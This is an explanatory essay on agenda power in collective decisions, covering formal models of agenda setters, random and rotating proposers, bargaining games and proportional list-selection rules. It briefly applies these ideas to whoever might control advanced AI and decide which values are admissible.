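# Sharing agenda power: citizen initiatives, petitions, and agenda setters who are drawn by lot or take turns

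## What agenda power is and how it can be shared

Agenda power is control over which options come up for a decision, how they are worded, and in what order they are considered. The person or body that holds it is the agenda setter. Every group that votes has one, because no group can vote on everything. The setter's choices can determine the result before anyone votes.

Suppose eleven people must choose one of four plans, A, B, C and D, for a vacant building site. Their preferences come from a worked example in Flanigan and Volić's *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a survey of mathematical research on voting. Five people rank the plans B, D, A, C. Four rank them C, A, B, D. The remaining two put A first and C second, and differ only on whether B or D comes last. Plan A would beat each of the others in a two-way vote, B and D by six to five and C by seven to four. But if a chair who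 likes B writes the ballot and offers only B and D, B wins ten to one. If a chair who likes C offers only C and B, C wins six to five. In each case the voters choose freely and honestly, and the votes are counted correctly. By choosing which two plans to offer, a chair can make any plan win except D, which loses to all the others.

Setting the agenda can also influence decisions in real committees. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a large flying club that had to decide by majority vote, at one meeting, which aircraft to keep. Earlier talks had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. The researchers belonged to the club and had a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that in some range of circumstances, controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control the decision, but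 they could not yet tell how wide that range was.

### Four voting terms

A *majority vote* passes any proposal that more than half of the voters support, which means at least six of the eleven above. If the rule requires a majority of all members, including those who are absent, a proposal needs a larger share of those present. In an assembly of 100 where 25 stay at home, it needs 51 of the 75 people in the room, or 68%.

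A *Condorcet winner*, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, is an option that beats every other option in a one-against-one majority vote. Plan A is one. Some groups have none, and then the order of the votes can matter as much as the list. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with three voters and four policies. One voter ranks the policies z, w, x, y; another x, y, z, w; the last y, z, w, x. Say that z is the law and the setter wants w. The setter proposes y, then x, then w. If the voters judge each proposal on its own, each one passes by two votes to one, and the group ends up with a policy that all three voters like less than the law they started with. (Foresight does not always rescue them, as Ali and colleagues go on to prove.)

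The *status quo* is the option that stays in force if a proposal fails. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, note that the law generally fixes it in advance, for instance at zero spending or at last year's spending. Where it is set can greatly change what voters will accept. Suppose voters want to spend 100 on a service and dislike a shortfall as much as an equal excess. If rejection means zero spending, they will accept a proposal of 180, because 180 is 80 away from what they want and zero is 100 away. If rejection means last year's 95, they will reject the same proposal, because 95 is only 5 away.

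A *minimal winning coalition* is the smallest group whose votes are enough to pass a proposal. In a council of five that divides a budget by majority vote, any three members form one. The member who makes the proposal needs to please only two colleagues and can leave the other two with nothing.

### Five points of control

In *Agenda Democracy*, Carpenter (2023) defines an agenda broadly, as the subset of items to which public institutions or public political activity are confined. The items may be ballot options, problems, solutions or the vocabulary people use to discuss them. On this view, restriction is not a fault in itself, since nobody can attend to every issue at once. Carpenter asks how far the agenda is from the one the people want, whether people it leaves out can contest it on equal terms, and whether the gap closes over time.

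An authority can hold agenda power in this sense at five points, and a reform that shares it at one point may leave the authority in control of the other four.

The most visible form of agenda power is the right to make proposals. In the local governments that Romer and Rosenthal described, a committee or bureau that provides a public service writes the spending proposal and citizens can only accept or reject it, which makes that body a monopoly agenda setter. Classical Athens instead gave citizens *isēgoria*, an equal right to speak and make proposals in the assembly. *Demos (a)kurios?*, a study of agenda power in ancient Greece, treats that right as a practical defence against oligarchs who would otherwise have dominated the agenda.

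A right to propose is of little use if a proposal needs more support than anyone can gather. The *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommends a signature requirement high enough to screen out questions of narrow interest but low enough that people can use the right in practice. That leaves a wide range, so whoever sets the number can quietly close the agenda. Deadlines and rules on who may collect signatures also make it harder to get a proposal onto the agenda. Matsusaka (2025) reports that after voters had used ballot measures to legalize marijuana, raise minimum wages and expand Medicaid, some American state legislators advanced laws that make direct democracy harder to use.

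A proposal must pass an admissibility test before it can go forward, however much popular support it has. Under the Venice Commission's guidelines, a text must respect all higher law, including international law and the principles of democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Its parts must also have an intrinsic connection, so that voters don't have to accept one provision to get another. States may add their own limits. Because the test can block a popular proposal, the Commission wants an impartial body to apply it before the vote, with a right of appeal in which a court preferably has the final say.

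Then someone has to word and order the options. Carpenter retells the well-known case of Chauncey Depew, a New York senator who weakened the drive for a constitutional amendment on the popular election of senators by tying it to federal enforcement of voting rights, which Southern senators would not accept. A setter can also strongly influence the outcome by offering only one version of an idea. According to the Australian Parliamentary Education Office's *Republic referendum*, a convention of more than 150 delegates backed a republic whose president would need the approval of two thirds of parliament, and in 1999 the government put that model to voters, who rejected it. Australians who wanted a republic with a directly elected president could choose only between this model and the monarchy.

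Finally, an initiative's effect depends on who carries it out. Gerber, Lupia and McCubbins (2004) point out in *When Does Government Limit the Impact of Voter Initiatives?* that many winning initiatives in American states and localities are later ignored or substantially altered. They explain that citizens often use the initiative to pass what powerful officials had blocked, and the same officials then have to put it into effect. The easiest way for officials to resist is to withhold money. If a measure needs funds and the legislature declines to authorize them, they observe, its effect on policy is negligible.

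### Four ways to share it

A *popular initiative* is a right to force a binding public vote on a proposal by collecting enough signatures. Citizens, rather than the authority, make the proposal and usually write the first draft. They have to meet a fixed signature threshold instead of relying on the authority's goodwill, although a legislature may keep the power to raise that threshold. Public bodies still decide whether a proposal is admissible and carry out the result. Parliament may also be allowed to put its own alternative, a counter-proposal, on the same ballot.

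A *petition* asks an authority to take something up. If the law requires the authority to consider and answer the request, the petitioners have an *agenda initiative*. Either way, petitioners gain only part of the right to propose, because the authority still decides whether anything comes to a vote. That part can still be worth having. Carpenter writes that antislavery campaigners in Britain, the British West Indies and the United States petitioned legislatures to take up a matter that much of the earlier debate had assumed they could not or should not touch.

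An *agenda council* picks the topics or options that another body will decide on. The councils discussed here use *sortition*, the selection of people for a public task by lot. The best-known design comes from *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* (Bouricius 2013). According to the summary in *Multi-Body Sortition*, by the Australian organization newDemocracy, the members are drawn from people interested in serving, receive a salary, sit for three years and decide which topics need new laws. Other bodies drawn by lot do the rest of the lawmaking. East Belgium has for some years had a permanent citizens' council with agenda-setting power, the first in the world according to Flanigan and Volić. Such a council chooses topics by a decision among its members instead of a signature threshold, and leaves drafting and execution to others.

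A *rotating or random proposer* shares agenda power over time. A recognition rule determines who may make the next proposal, either by turns or by lot. The right to make and word proposals no longer belongs to a permanent chair, but whoever has the turn is a monopoly agenda setter until it ends. The recognition rule doesn't change the support a proposal needs, the test for whether it is admissible, or how it is carried out.

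None of the devices on this list changes by itself who carries out the result, and none requires the authority to give up the admissibility test. In ordinary politics, courts, elections and a free press partly make up for these limits.

### The question about advanced AI

Much of that outside help could be missing if a company, a state or a small group came to direct the most capable AI systems. If people relied on those systems to allocate resources, run public administration and design institutions, this actor, the controller of advanced AI, might also get to decide which values count in decisions meant to last, such as how to divide a much larger stock of wealth or which laws later majorities may never repeal. The *list of admissible values* is the set of moral, religious and political outlooks that may compete for influence over such a decision. Whoever writes the list holds agenda power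 over the decision.

A fair vote would not fix this, because equal votes, secret ballots and an honest count apply only to the options on the ballot. If plan A is left off the ballot in the building-site example, C becomes the Condorcet winner, beating both B and D by six votes to five. A voting method that finds the Condorcet winner will correctly choose C, even though seven of the eleven voters prefer A. The count won't show that anyone wanted A. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, whom Carpenter quotes on this point, described something similar in the segregated South, where the system kept race relations out of politics and people did not start fights they were certain to suffer for. He wrote in 1960 that repression can then take on "the guise of a false unanimity".

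Some exclusions are hard to object to. Few people would want a movement devoted to torture to bid for a share of the future, and the Venice Commission would keep proposals contrary to human rights off the ballot. But the Commission's test refers to written law, and a court can overrule the body that applies it. A rule that bars values "too abhorrent to consider" is not based on any such text. Nearly every large moral tradition contains something that another finds abhorrent, whether about abortion, the killing of animals, apostasy or inherited wealth. A controller could therefore remove one rival for its harshest doctrine and the next for a milder one, giving a plausible reason each time, until little remained on the list besides the controller's own outlook. This is an inference from how admissibility tests generally work. Even a sincere controller could do this, since a sincere person may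 find many things abhorrent.

Software already plays a small part in deciding what reaches a vote. In participatory budgeting, residents suggest projects for a fixed sum of public money, a smaller group refines the list, and the public votes on the remaining projects. Flanigan and Volić judge that the middle stage has immense power over the outcome and that researchers have comparatively neglected it. Machine-learning tools now help to classify, summarize and filter the suggestions, including in some real budgeting exercises. It is still an open question what guarantees these tools should meet, for example on the diversity of the projects that survive. The stakes in a city budget are modest, and a city that dislikes its filter can replace it. It is much less clear whether anyone could hold a controller of advanced AI to a rule about sharing the agenda.

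### Kinds of evidence

Formal models are one of several very different sources of knowledge about these devices. They can prove that a rule leads to a certain result, provided that people behave as the model assumes. Simulations also depend on such assumptions. Flanigan and Volić describe simulations, built on survey data, in which methods that pick the Condorcet winner elected centrists more often than instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate round by round. Later work made the voters more realistic, with about 35% of them naming only one candidate, and the difference largely disappeared.

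In a laboratory experiment, a researcher can change the recognition rule, hold everything else constant and see what people do, but the stakes are small and the participants are strangers who may never meet again. The records of working institutions cover long series of cases with real stakes. They are harder to interpret, because places that grant their citizens an initiative differ in other ways from places that do not, and because proposals that nobody launched leave no record. Case reports on single councils or reforms show how a device was captured or underfunded, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens.

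Trials of public input at AI companies come closest to the problem of the controller, but they are recent and few, and a company that runs one can keep all five points of control for itself. Such a trial can show that many people are able to give usable answers about how an AI system should behave, but not that the company would accept an answer it disliked.

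## Models of one agenda setter, proposers drawn by lot and proposers who take turns

A chair who can make a new proposal after every vote has far more power than one who writes a single ballot and can choose only among the options that would win on it. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that, when policies can differ in many respects, a chair who keeps making proposals can reach any outcome through a series of majority votes, provided that voters judge each proposal without considering what may follow.

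Shepsle and Weingast found in 1984 that voters who look ahead can hold a setter back, as Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) recall in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, the published version of the paper behind the earlier example of the policies w, x, y and z. But Shepsle and Weingast assumed that the setter announces the whole series of proposals beforehand and sticks to it. In many legislatures a chair can wait for the result of one vote before choosing the next motion, and that freedom matters a great deal.

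### One setter who keeps proposing

Ali and colleagues model a setter and an odd number of voters over a fixed number of rounds. In each round the setter proposes a policy, and the voters choose by majority between it and the current default. The winner becomes the default for the next round, and the winner of the last round becomes law. The voters foresee how later rounds will go. The setter cannot commit in advance to make or withhold any later proposal.

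They call a problem *manipulable* if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is some other policy that both the setter and a majority of voters strictly prefer. They prove that, with enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite policy from every starting point if and only if the problem is manipulable. If the list of options is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two of them, one round fewer than the number of options is enough.

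The four-policy example needs three rounds. The law is z, and the setter ranks the policies w, x, y, z. The three voters' rankings, as before, are z, w, x, y; x, y, z, w; and y, z, w, x. Working backward from the last vote shows what happens.

In round three, nobody has to think about what comes next. If z still stands, the setter can pass only y, with the votes of the second and third voters. If y stands, she passes x, and if x stands, she passes w.

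Suppose z still stands in round two and the setter proposes y. The voters know that keeping z leads to y in round three, and that accepting y leads to x. The first and second voters prefer x to y, so they vote for y and the group ends with x. Suppose instead that y stands in round two and the setter proposes x. Keeping y leads to x, and accepting x leads to w. The first and third voters prefer w to x, so they accept x.

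It follows that in round one the setter proposes y against z. Rejecting y leads eventually to x, and accepting it leads to w. The first and third voters prefer w to x, so they accept y, and they later pass x and then w for the same reason. The table shows which policy becomes law from each starting point.

| Policy standing | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
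| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

The voters still end up with a policy that they all like less than z, even though they foresee this. They could keep z by voting down every proposal, but the second and third voters would break such a pact at the last vote because they prefer y to z. Once the voters know that z will be replaced, they are choosing only among replacements, and on each choice the setter finds two voters who will side with her.

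The theorem also shows when voters are safer. If a majority preferred x to both z and w, x would be a Condorcet winner. A setter who started from z would then get x and nothing better, however many rounds she had, because there would be no policy that both she and a majority preferred to x.

How often problems are manipulable depends largely on how many dimensions, or separate matters, they involve. Ali and colleagues place policies in a space where each person has an ideal point and judges a policy by its distance from that point. With one dimension, the setter cannot improve on any policy between her own ideal and that of the median voter, who has half the other voters on each side. With three or more dimensions, the problem is manipulable, and exceptions arise only by coincidence.

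The proof is geometric. From any policy other than the setter's ideal, there are small sideways moves that lead neither toward that ideal nor away from it. In three dimensions these moves form a plane, and a majority of voters will nearly always favor some direction on it. A short step in that direction leaves the setter almost no worse off. If she then tilts the step slightly toward her own ideal, she gains more than she lost, and the majority still comes out ahead. On a single scale there are no sideways moves, and in two dimensions they form only a line, on which voters who favor opposite directions can balance each other out.

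The conclusion holds even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter's ideal lies far from all of theirs. But it assumes enough rounds and a setter who can propose anything in the space. With a short list of separate options, whether the problem is manipulable depends on who prefers what.

A setter therefore gains by bundling. If a decision involves only one or two issues, she can make the whole package manipulable by adding a third, even one on which the law already suits her. Allowing proposals to include payments or local projects makes the problem manipulable under a much wider range of voting rules. Any rule that gives no single voter a veto is then manipulable, because the setter can always take something from one voter and spread it over herself and everyone else. If a proposal needs q of n votes, n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, are enough. Three rounds are enough for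 any requirement up to two thirds, and five for a rule that requires 80 votes out of 100. In equilibrium the setter pays nobody, because the possibility of payments is enough.

The setter is weaker without a deadline. Ali and colleagues rework the example under a rule from earlier research, in which bargaining ends only when the setter re-proposes the current policy or loses a vote. Under this rule x can never be the final result, because the setter would always go on from x to w. A majority prefers y to w, so the voters refuse to leave y once it is in place, and a setter who starts from z gets y. With a deadline, she could stop at x because time had run out. A setter therefore has reason to invent a deadline, and in problems that involve payments, it is enough if the voters learn of it three rounds ahead.

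### Proposers drawn by lot

A permanent setter is weakest when the options lie on a single scale, but even then she can exploit an unpopular status quo, as in the earlier spending example. Suppose opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that the median voter wants 0.5, and the status quo is 0.2. A setter who wants 0.8 can get essentially that, because 0.8 is no further from 0.5 than 0.2 is.

*Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2026) replaces the permanent setter with a lottery. In each round, a person drawn at random from the whole population makes a proposal, and everyone votes between it and the standing policy. The winner carries over to the next round, and the winner of the last round takes effect. There are at least two rounds, and everyone knows the number in advance.

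Their assumptions are strict. Each person has one ideal point on a line and dislikes an outcome in proportion to the square of its distance from that point. Everyone knows how opinion is distributed, though not who holds which view. The population is so large that nobody proposes twice and no proposal reveals anything new about public opinion. The distribution may lean to one side, but only to a limited degree relative to its spread.

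The last proposer can pass anything between the status quo and its mirror image on the other side of the median. If the status quo is 0.2 and the median is 0.5, that range runs from 0.2 to 0.8. A proposer whose ideal lies inside the range gets it, and otherwise the result is the end of the range nearer to that ideal. If the status quo is already at the median, the range is a single point and the last proposer can change nothing.

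Suppose there are two rounds and the first proposer drawn has an ideal of 0.8. If she proposes 0.5, it passes and stays, and her loss is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. If she proposes 0.8, the second proposer can obtain any outcome from 0.2 to 0.8, whether or not her proposal passes. With probability 0.2, the second proposer's ideal lies below 0.2 and the outcome is 0.2, which adds 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072 to the first proposer's expected loss. An ideal above 0.8 is equally likely and adds nothing. Ideals between 0.2 and 0.8 add another 0.072. Her expected loss is then 0.144, so she does better by proposing 0.5.

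A partial compromise, such as proposing 0.6, would also leave her worse off, by about 0.099. Whatever she proposes, the average outcome remains 0.5, because the next proposer is as likely to come from one side as from the other, so moving away from the median only adds risk. Every voter faces the same comparison, so all of them prefer a certain 0.5 to the gamble. Voters who don't look ahead and simply compare 0.5 with 0.2 also pass 0.5, with 65% of the vote. Gersbach and Valkanova prove that simple and far-sighted voting generally agree in this way when proposers follow the equilibrium strategy.

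If the first proposer were also the last, she would ask for 0.8 and get it. She asks for less because someone else proposes in the second round.

When opinion is bunched toward one end, a proposer at the far end may dislike the median almost as much as anything beyond it, so she may gamble on proposing her own ideal. This gamble keeps the median from winning only if the status quo is also extreme and every proposer before the last comes from the same far end. The chance of drawing such a series of proposers is at most one half with two rounds, and this upper limit halves with each extra round, to about 3% with six.

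This result also holds without a lottery. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2004), in *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making*, study members who propose in a fixed order that they all know, again with each winner becoming the new status quo. If a Condorcet winner exists, it prevails as long as more than half of the members get a turn or one proposer likes it best. Once someone has proposed it, no later motion can replace it. If the group were heading for any other result, a majority would prefer the Condorcet winner, so at least one proposer would belong to that majority and would propose it. A group of 101 needs 51 different proposers for this guarantee, whereas two or a few rounds are enough with the lottery.

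Both procedures depend on proposers being allowed to propose the winning option. In the example, suppose whoever runs the admissibility test bars every new proposal below 0.7. Then 0.7, which beats the status quo of 0.2 by 55% to 45%, becomes the Condorcet winner of the shortened list, as plan C did once plan A was off the building-site ballot. Even fairly chosen proposers could not propose 0.5.

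A minority does not gain a share of the result either. People with ideals above 0.9 make up a tenth of the population and can expect a tenth of the turns, but the outcome is still 0.5. In this model, random recognition shifts power from the chair to the median voter.

### When there is no middle to propose

When policy has several dimensions, proposers can lose their reason to moderate, because there may be no option that is safe from the next proposer. In the example with four policies, suppose the three voters draw lots for the last proposal, without the setter. If z stands, the second and third voters would each propose y and win, while the first would leave z in place, so z survives with a probability of one third. If y stands, it gives way to x two times out of three, and if x stands, it gives way to z two times out of three. An earlier proposer who wanted to protect herself from the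 next draw would have nothing to propose that was likely to last.

The policy w does worse. If w stands, each of the three voters can replace it with something that at least two of them prefer. If any other policy stands, no voter is both able and willing to replace it with w. Drawing the last proposer from among the voters thus protects them from a policy that they all like less than z. But they lose a predictable compromise, because the result now depends on the draw and on which policy was standing before it.

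Gersbach and Valkanova suggest only that random proposers offer a probabilistic way out of such cycles. They leave to later research how people would behave strategically and whether the process would settle. That gap matters for a choice among moral and religious outlooks, which would probably not line up on one scale. If they don't, a permanent setter would have nearly unlimited power over the choice, and the proof that random proposers reach the middle position would not apply. This is an inference from models of policies in general.

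### Dividing a prize by lot

Dividing a sum of money is the clearest case without a Condorcet winner. For any division a group might choose, a majority would prefer another in which one member's share is spread among the others.

The standard model comes from a 1989 paper by David Baron and John Ferejohn. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of laboratory research, describes its usual form. A committee of n members divides one unit of money. One member, drawn by lot with equal chances, proposes a division, and the committee votes on it immediately. If at least q members agree, counting the proposer, the division takes effect and the game ends. Otherwise, the committee draws again. Money agreed on one round later is worth d times as much, where the discount factor d lies between 0 and 1.

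The proposer's share follows from the price of a vote. Every member has the same prospects before a draw, and in equilibrium the committee agrees immediately, so a member who waits for the next round can expect 1/n of the money. Seen from today, that is worth d/n. A proposer therefore offers d/n to each of q − 1 colleagues, who accept, and gives the others nothing. She keeps

1 − (q − 1)d/n.

A member has one chance in n of proposing and q − 1 chances in n of receiving d/n as a partner. The member's expected share is therefore exactly 1/n, which is consistent with the expectation assumed in the answer.

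With three members, majority rule and a discount factor (d) of 0.9, the proposer keeps 0.70, one colleague gets 0.30 and the third member gets nothing. With 101 members, the proposer keeps about 0.55, fifty members get less than 0.01 each and the other fifty get nothing. Without discounting (d = 1), the proposer keeps two thirds in the group of three and about 0.505 in the group of 101. This recognition rule therefore gives members equal expected shares before the draw but very unequal shares afterwards. In laboratory experiments, proposers share more than the formula predicts.

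A stricter voting rule reduces the proposer's advantage. If all n members must agree, the proposer has to give each of the others d/n and keeps 1 − (n − 1)d/n, which approaches an equal share as the loss from delay shrinks.

Economists derive the formula by considering only strategies that ignore what people proposed or voted for in earlier rounds. Without this restriction, a large and patient enough committee can sustain any division, because members can punish those who depart from it. The formula describes the simplest equilibrium, and groups with long memories and firm customs might behave quite differently.

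### A known order of turns

Taking turns looks at least as fair as drawing lots. In the same game it can hand the whole prize to whoever goes first.

*Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan, 2014) begins with a group dividing a dollar over two rounds. Everyone knows that Alice will propose first and Carol second. If the group rejects Alice's plan, Carol will keep the entire dollar, because the others get nothing if her plan fails too. Every member except Carol therefore expects nothing from waiting, so Alice can propose to keep the entire dollar and win a majority without Carol's vote.

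More rounds do not help the others. Suppose Bob, who knows he is not the next proposer, holds out for one cent from Alice. He must expect Carol, who is next, to give him more than a cent in some circumstances, to make up for the delay. Carol would pay that much only if she could find no cheaper votes, so someone who is not next after her must also be holding out for that amount. That person must in turn expect still more from Carol's successor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected offer grows by a ninth each round and exceeds the whole dollar after 44 rounds. Nobody can offer more than a dollar, so Bob has no reason to hold out.

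The general theorem applies when a proposal can pass without unanimous consent and, whenever someone makes a proposal, the group can already rule out at least q members as the next proposer. The first proposer then takes everything, however patient the members are. Members whose turn comes later gain nothing from that prospect, because the person who proposes just before them will be able to ignore them too.

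A fixed rota meets the condition because it rules out every member but one as the next proposer. Rotation among three or more parties also meets it when no party comes close to a majority, even if each party's proposer is drawn by lot. A shortlist of nominees meets it if the list names fewer than half the members and is announced one round ahead. Even a chair who picks each proposer freely can meet it if everyone knows whom the chair favours.

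The timing of a lottery also matters. In the Baron–Ferejohn game, the committee draws the next proposer only after it rejects a proposal. If it draws the next proposer before voting on the current proposal, members know who can safely be ignored, and the first proposer again takes everything.

The first proposer keeps a larger share when members know more about who will propose next. With three members, majority rule and almost no loss from delay, she keeps two thirds if nobody knows anything about the next draw. If the group always knows one member who will not be next, her expected share rises to about 0.78. If it knows two, she keeps everything. In a very large assembly, again with almost no loss from delay, ruling out a quarter of the members as the next proposer raises her share from one half to 0.6, and ruling out two fifths raises it to 0.75.

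This inequality comes from combining a known order of proposers with a rule that lets a proposer ignore some of the members. If every member must consent, a proposer cannot leave anyone out, and a fixed rota produces nearly equal shares among patient people. Ali, Bernheim and Fan conclude that reforms meant to increase transparency, or to give each member a turn, may make the results less equal.

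They also expect the effect to weaken when interests overlap. If members are choosing the level of one public service and cannot pay each other, a Condorcet winner exists, and they conjecture that the result will stay near it even when the order of proposers is known. The proof by Bernheim and colleagues supports this conclusion for groups in which each accepted proposal becomes the new status quo.

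### When the last proposer dominates

Alice's game ends once a proposal is accepted. Many legislatures can later amend what they have passed, which shifts the advantage from the first proposer to the last.

Bernheim and colleagues analyse pork-barrel politics, in which each member wants a local project that benefits only that member but costs everyone something. In a council of five, for example, each project is worth 4 to its owner and costs every member, including the owner, about 1. The costs differ slightly so that nobody is indifferent. The council starts with no projects. If only one member may propose, and only once, she will bundle her own project with those of two other members. The three owners each gain about 1, and the other two members each lose about 3.

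If at least four of the five members make proposals in a known order, and each proposal that passes becomes the new status quo, the final outcome includes only the last proposer's project. Compared with the council never meeting, she gains 3 and each of the other four loses 1, even though a majority supported every motion that passed.

In the final round, the last proposer needs only two more votes, so whatever stands at that point, she will pass a package with her own project and at most two others. At least two members will be left out and will have to help pay for three projects. In earlier rounds, these two prefer her project alone, which costs them 1 instead of 3. Together with her they form a majority of three, and they remove every other project before the last round. Giving more members the right to propose creates the opportunities to do this, and so concentrates power in the last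 proposer's hands.

The members do not need to know the full order for this to happen. Suppose a lottery picks the proposer each round, never the same person twice in a row, and the members learn each name one round ahead and learn which round is the last at least two rounds ahead. If the projects cost about the same, the last proposer gets her way with probability at least 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members, or 99% for 101 members.

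If the group learns who will propose only when each round begins, and the process stops without warning, the last proposer does not always dictate the outcome. Bernheim and colleagues raise this possibility but do not work out how much protection it offers in general. Ali and colleagues similarly found that a single setter loses power when there is no deadline. For divisible prizes, at least, these results support keeping both the next proposer and the final round uncertain. When the options lie on a single scale, a public deadline does no harm, because the median can win well before it arrives.

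### One turn each, in an unknown order

Some groups let each member propose only once and don't reveal who is next until each draw. Kim's *One Bite at the Apple* (2022) studies this rule when a group divides a prize. A member whose proposal fails drops out of later draws. As in Alice's game, the first accepted proposal is final.

Suppose the first proposal fails. Its author can never propose again, so she will accept any offer, however small, and the remaining n − 1 members have the whole prize to themselves. Each can expect 1/(n − 1) of it, slightly more than when the failed proposer could return. Votes therefore cost the first proposer d/(n − 1) each, and she keeps

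1 − (q − 1)d/(n − 1).

Under majority rule with an odd number of members, this equals 1 − d/2 regardless of group size. The table compares it with the two other recognition rules for a discount factor of 0.9.

| Who may propose next | First proposer's share, 3 members | First proposer's share, 101 members |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by a new draw each round | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Anyone who has not yet proposed, by a new draw each round | 0.55 | 0.55 |
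| Members in an order known from the start | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Giving each member only one turn therefore limits the proposer noticeably in a small committee but hardly at all in a large one. Under unanimity it limits her too much. Everyone else still has a turn to wait for and she does not, so she keeps only 1 − d, which falls to zero when members lose nothing by waiting.

In both the second and third rows of the table, every member gets exactly one turn, and the rows differ only in what members know about the order. Even when the order is unknown, the list of possible proposers shrinks as turns pass. If a majority-rule group ever reached round q, enough members would have no turns left to form a majority with the current proposer, and she could take everything.

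### Vetoes and amendments

Ali, Bernheim and Fan examine two ways to limit the first proposer's power in a group that knows its order of turns. One is to give certain members a veto. A member with a veto can block every plan until her own turn comes, so a proposer has to offer her a share to win her agreement now. When members lose almost nothing by waiting and a lottery picks each proposer one round ahead, the members with vetoes split the prize equally. A first proposer without a veto gets almost nothing, and the other members without vetoes get nothing. Giving a few members a veto therefore moves the advantage from one person to a small group. If every member has a veto, the group needs unanimity, and any one member can hold up an agreement.

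The other remedy is open amendment. After the first proposal, several members drawn by lot may each offer an amendment or move the proposal to a vote. They will move it to a vote only if it gives them about as much as they could gain by amending it. With k such members, the first proposer keeps 1/(1 + dk) and each of them gets d/(1 + dk). This is one equilibrium of the game, and the three economists conjecture that it is the only one of the kind they study.

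With a discount factor of 0.9, a single amender reduces the proposer's share from 1 to 0.53 and gets the other 0.47. In a council of five where all four colleagues may amend, the proposer keeps 0.22 and each colleague gets just under 0.20, close to an equal division. With the same four amenders in an assembly of 101, the five shares stay the same and the other 96 members get nothing.

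## Models of how support is turned into places on a list

A lottery or a rota changes who proposes, but a small minority may still have none of its proposals put to a vote. Another approach is to set a rule for which proposals make the list of options. Anyone may propose, people sign whatever they support, and a fixed formula turns the signatures into places on the list.

The simplest formula is a signature threshold, which gives a place on the list to any proposal that a set share of people support. In Madrid, for example, a proposal on the city's online platform goes to a binding public poll once 1% of citizens support it (Janssens and Van De Putte, 2026, *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation*). The familiar alternative is to rank proposals by popularity and take the top few.

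Suppose 100 people must fill a list of five places. Sixty sign five near-identical proposals, A1 to A5. Twenty sign only B, and the other twenty sign only C. Ranking by popularity gives the majority all five places. A threshold of 20 signatures lets in B and C, but also all five versions of A, so the list grows to seven.

If each of 100 people can sign only one proposal, a threshold of 20 signatures admits at most 100/20 = 5 proposals. In general, n people and a threshold of t signatures produce at most n/t places. This limit no longer applies when people can sign several proposals, and a short list then needs a rule that takes account of who already has a proposal they support on it.

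### Justified representation

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) defines a minimum guarantee for such lists. Suppose n people each approve any number of options, and the list has k places. The list provides *justified representation* if every group of at least n/k people who all approve the same option includes someone who approves an option on the list.

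In the example, n/k is 20. A list of five As fails because B's twenty backers all approve B but nothing on the list. The same is true for C, so any list that meets the guarantee must include both B and C, along with at least one A. Aziz and colleagues show that choosing the most popular options can fail to meet the guarantee whenever the list has three or more places.

A simple procedure always finds a list that passes. The organiser lists the option with the most supporters, crosses those supporters off, and counts again among the people who remain. Suppose that after k rounds some group of n/k people supported a common option but nothing on the list. Their option would have had at least n/k remaining supporters in every round, so each option the organiser chose instead must have had at least n/k supporters not yet crossed off. Over k rounds the organiser would have crossed off all n people,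 including the group, so no such group can exist.

Checking a finished list is just as easy. For each option left off, anyone with the ballots can count its supporters who support no option on the list. If any count reaches n/k, the list fails.

The guarantee has three limits. It requires only that one member of a group approve something on the list, so if one of B's backers also approves A1, a list with A1 can leave B out. An option with a place on the list can still lose the later vote, as B would to A1 by 60 to 20 if C's backers didn't vote. The guarantee also covers only options that people were able to approve. If an admissibility test removes B and C beforehand, their backers have no option in common, and the list of five As meets the definition.

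### Places for larger groups

If the organiser crosses off every supporter of a listed option, a group of 60 gets one place, the same as a group of 20. In the example, the organiser lists A1, B and C and then has no supporters left to count, so the last two places can go to any options. Aziz and colleagues describe a variant that uses up only n/k signatures for each place. The table compares the results of the different rules for the same 100 people.

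| Rule | List |
|---|---|
| Five most popular | A1, A2, A3, A4, A5 |
| Threshold of 20, no limit on length | A1, A2, A3, A4, A5, B, C |
| Cross off all supporters of each listed option | A1, B, C and any two others |
| Cross off 20 supporters for each listed option | A1, A2, A3, B, C |

The last list also meets a stronger condition, *extended justified representation*. If a group has at least ℓ times n/k members who agree on ℓ options, at least one of them must approve ℓ options on the list. The majority has three times 20 members, so it can claim three places.

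A rule that the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895 always satisfies this condition. Each person adds 1 point to a list's score for the first option on it that she approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. A list with three As, B and C scores 60 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) + 20 + 20 = 150. Four As and B score 145, and five As score 137. But finding the highest-scoring list can take a computer impractically long when there are many options.

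A group may also have a complaint even if its members do not all approve the same option. Forty of the 100 people have a claim to two places. They have reason to object if they can name two options and each of them approves more of those two than of all the options on the existing list. Lists that no group can object to in this way form the *core*. *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (Peters 2025) proves that Thiele's rule always picks a core list when there are at most seven places.

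In *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) settled an open question by proving that a core list exists for every length, and they gave an efficient way to find one. In their proof, each person has one unit to spend on listed options that she approves, and must keep at least as much as her largest payment. No listed option may receive more than n/k in total, and the supporters of any unlisted option must together have less than n/k left unspent.

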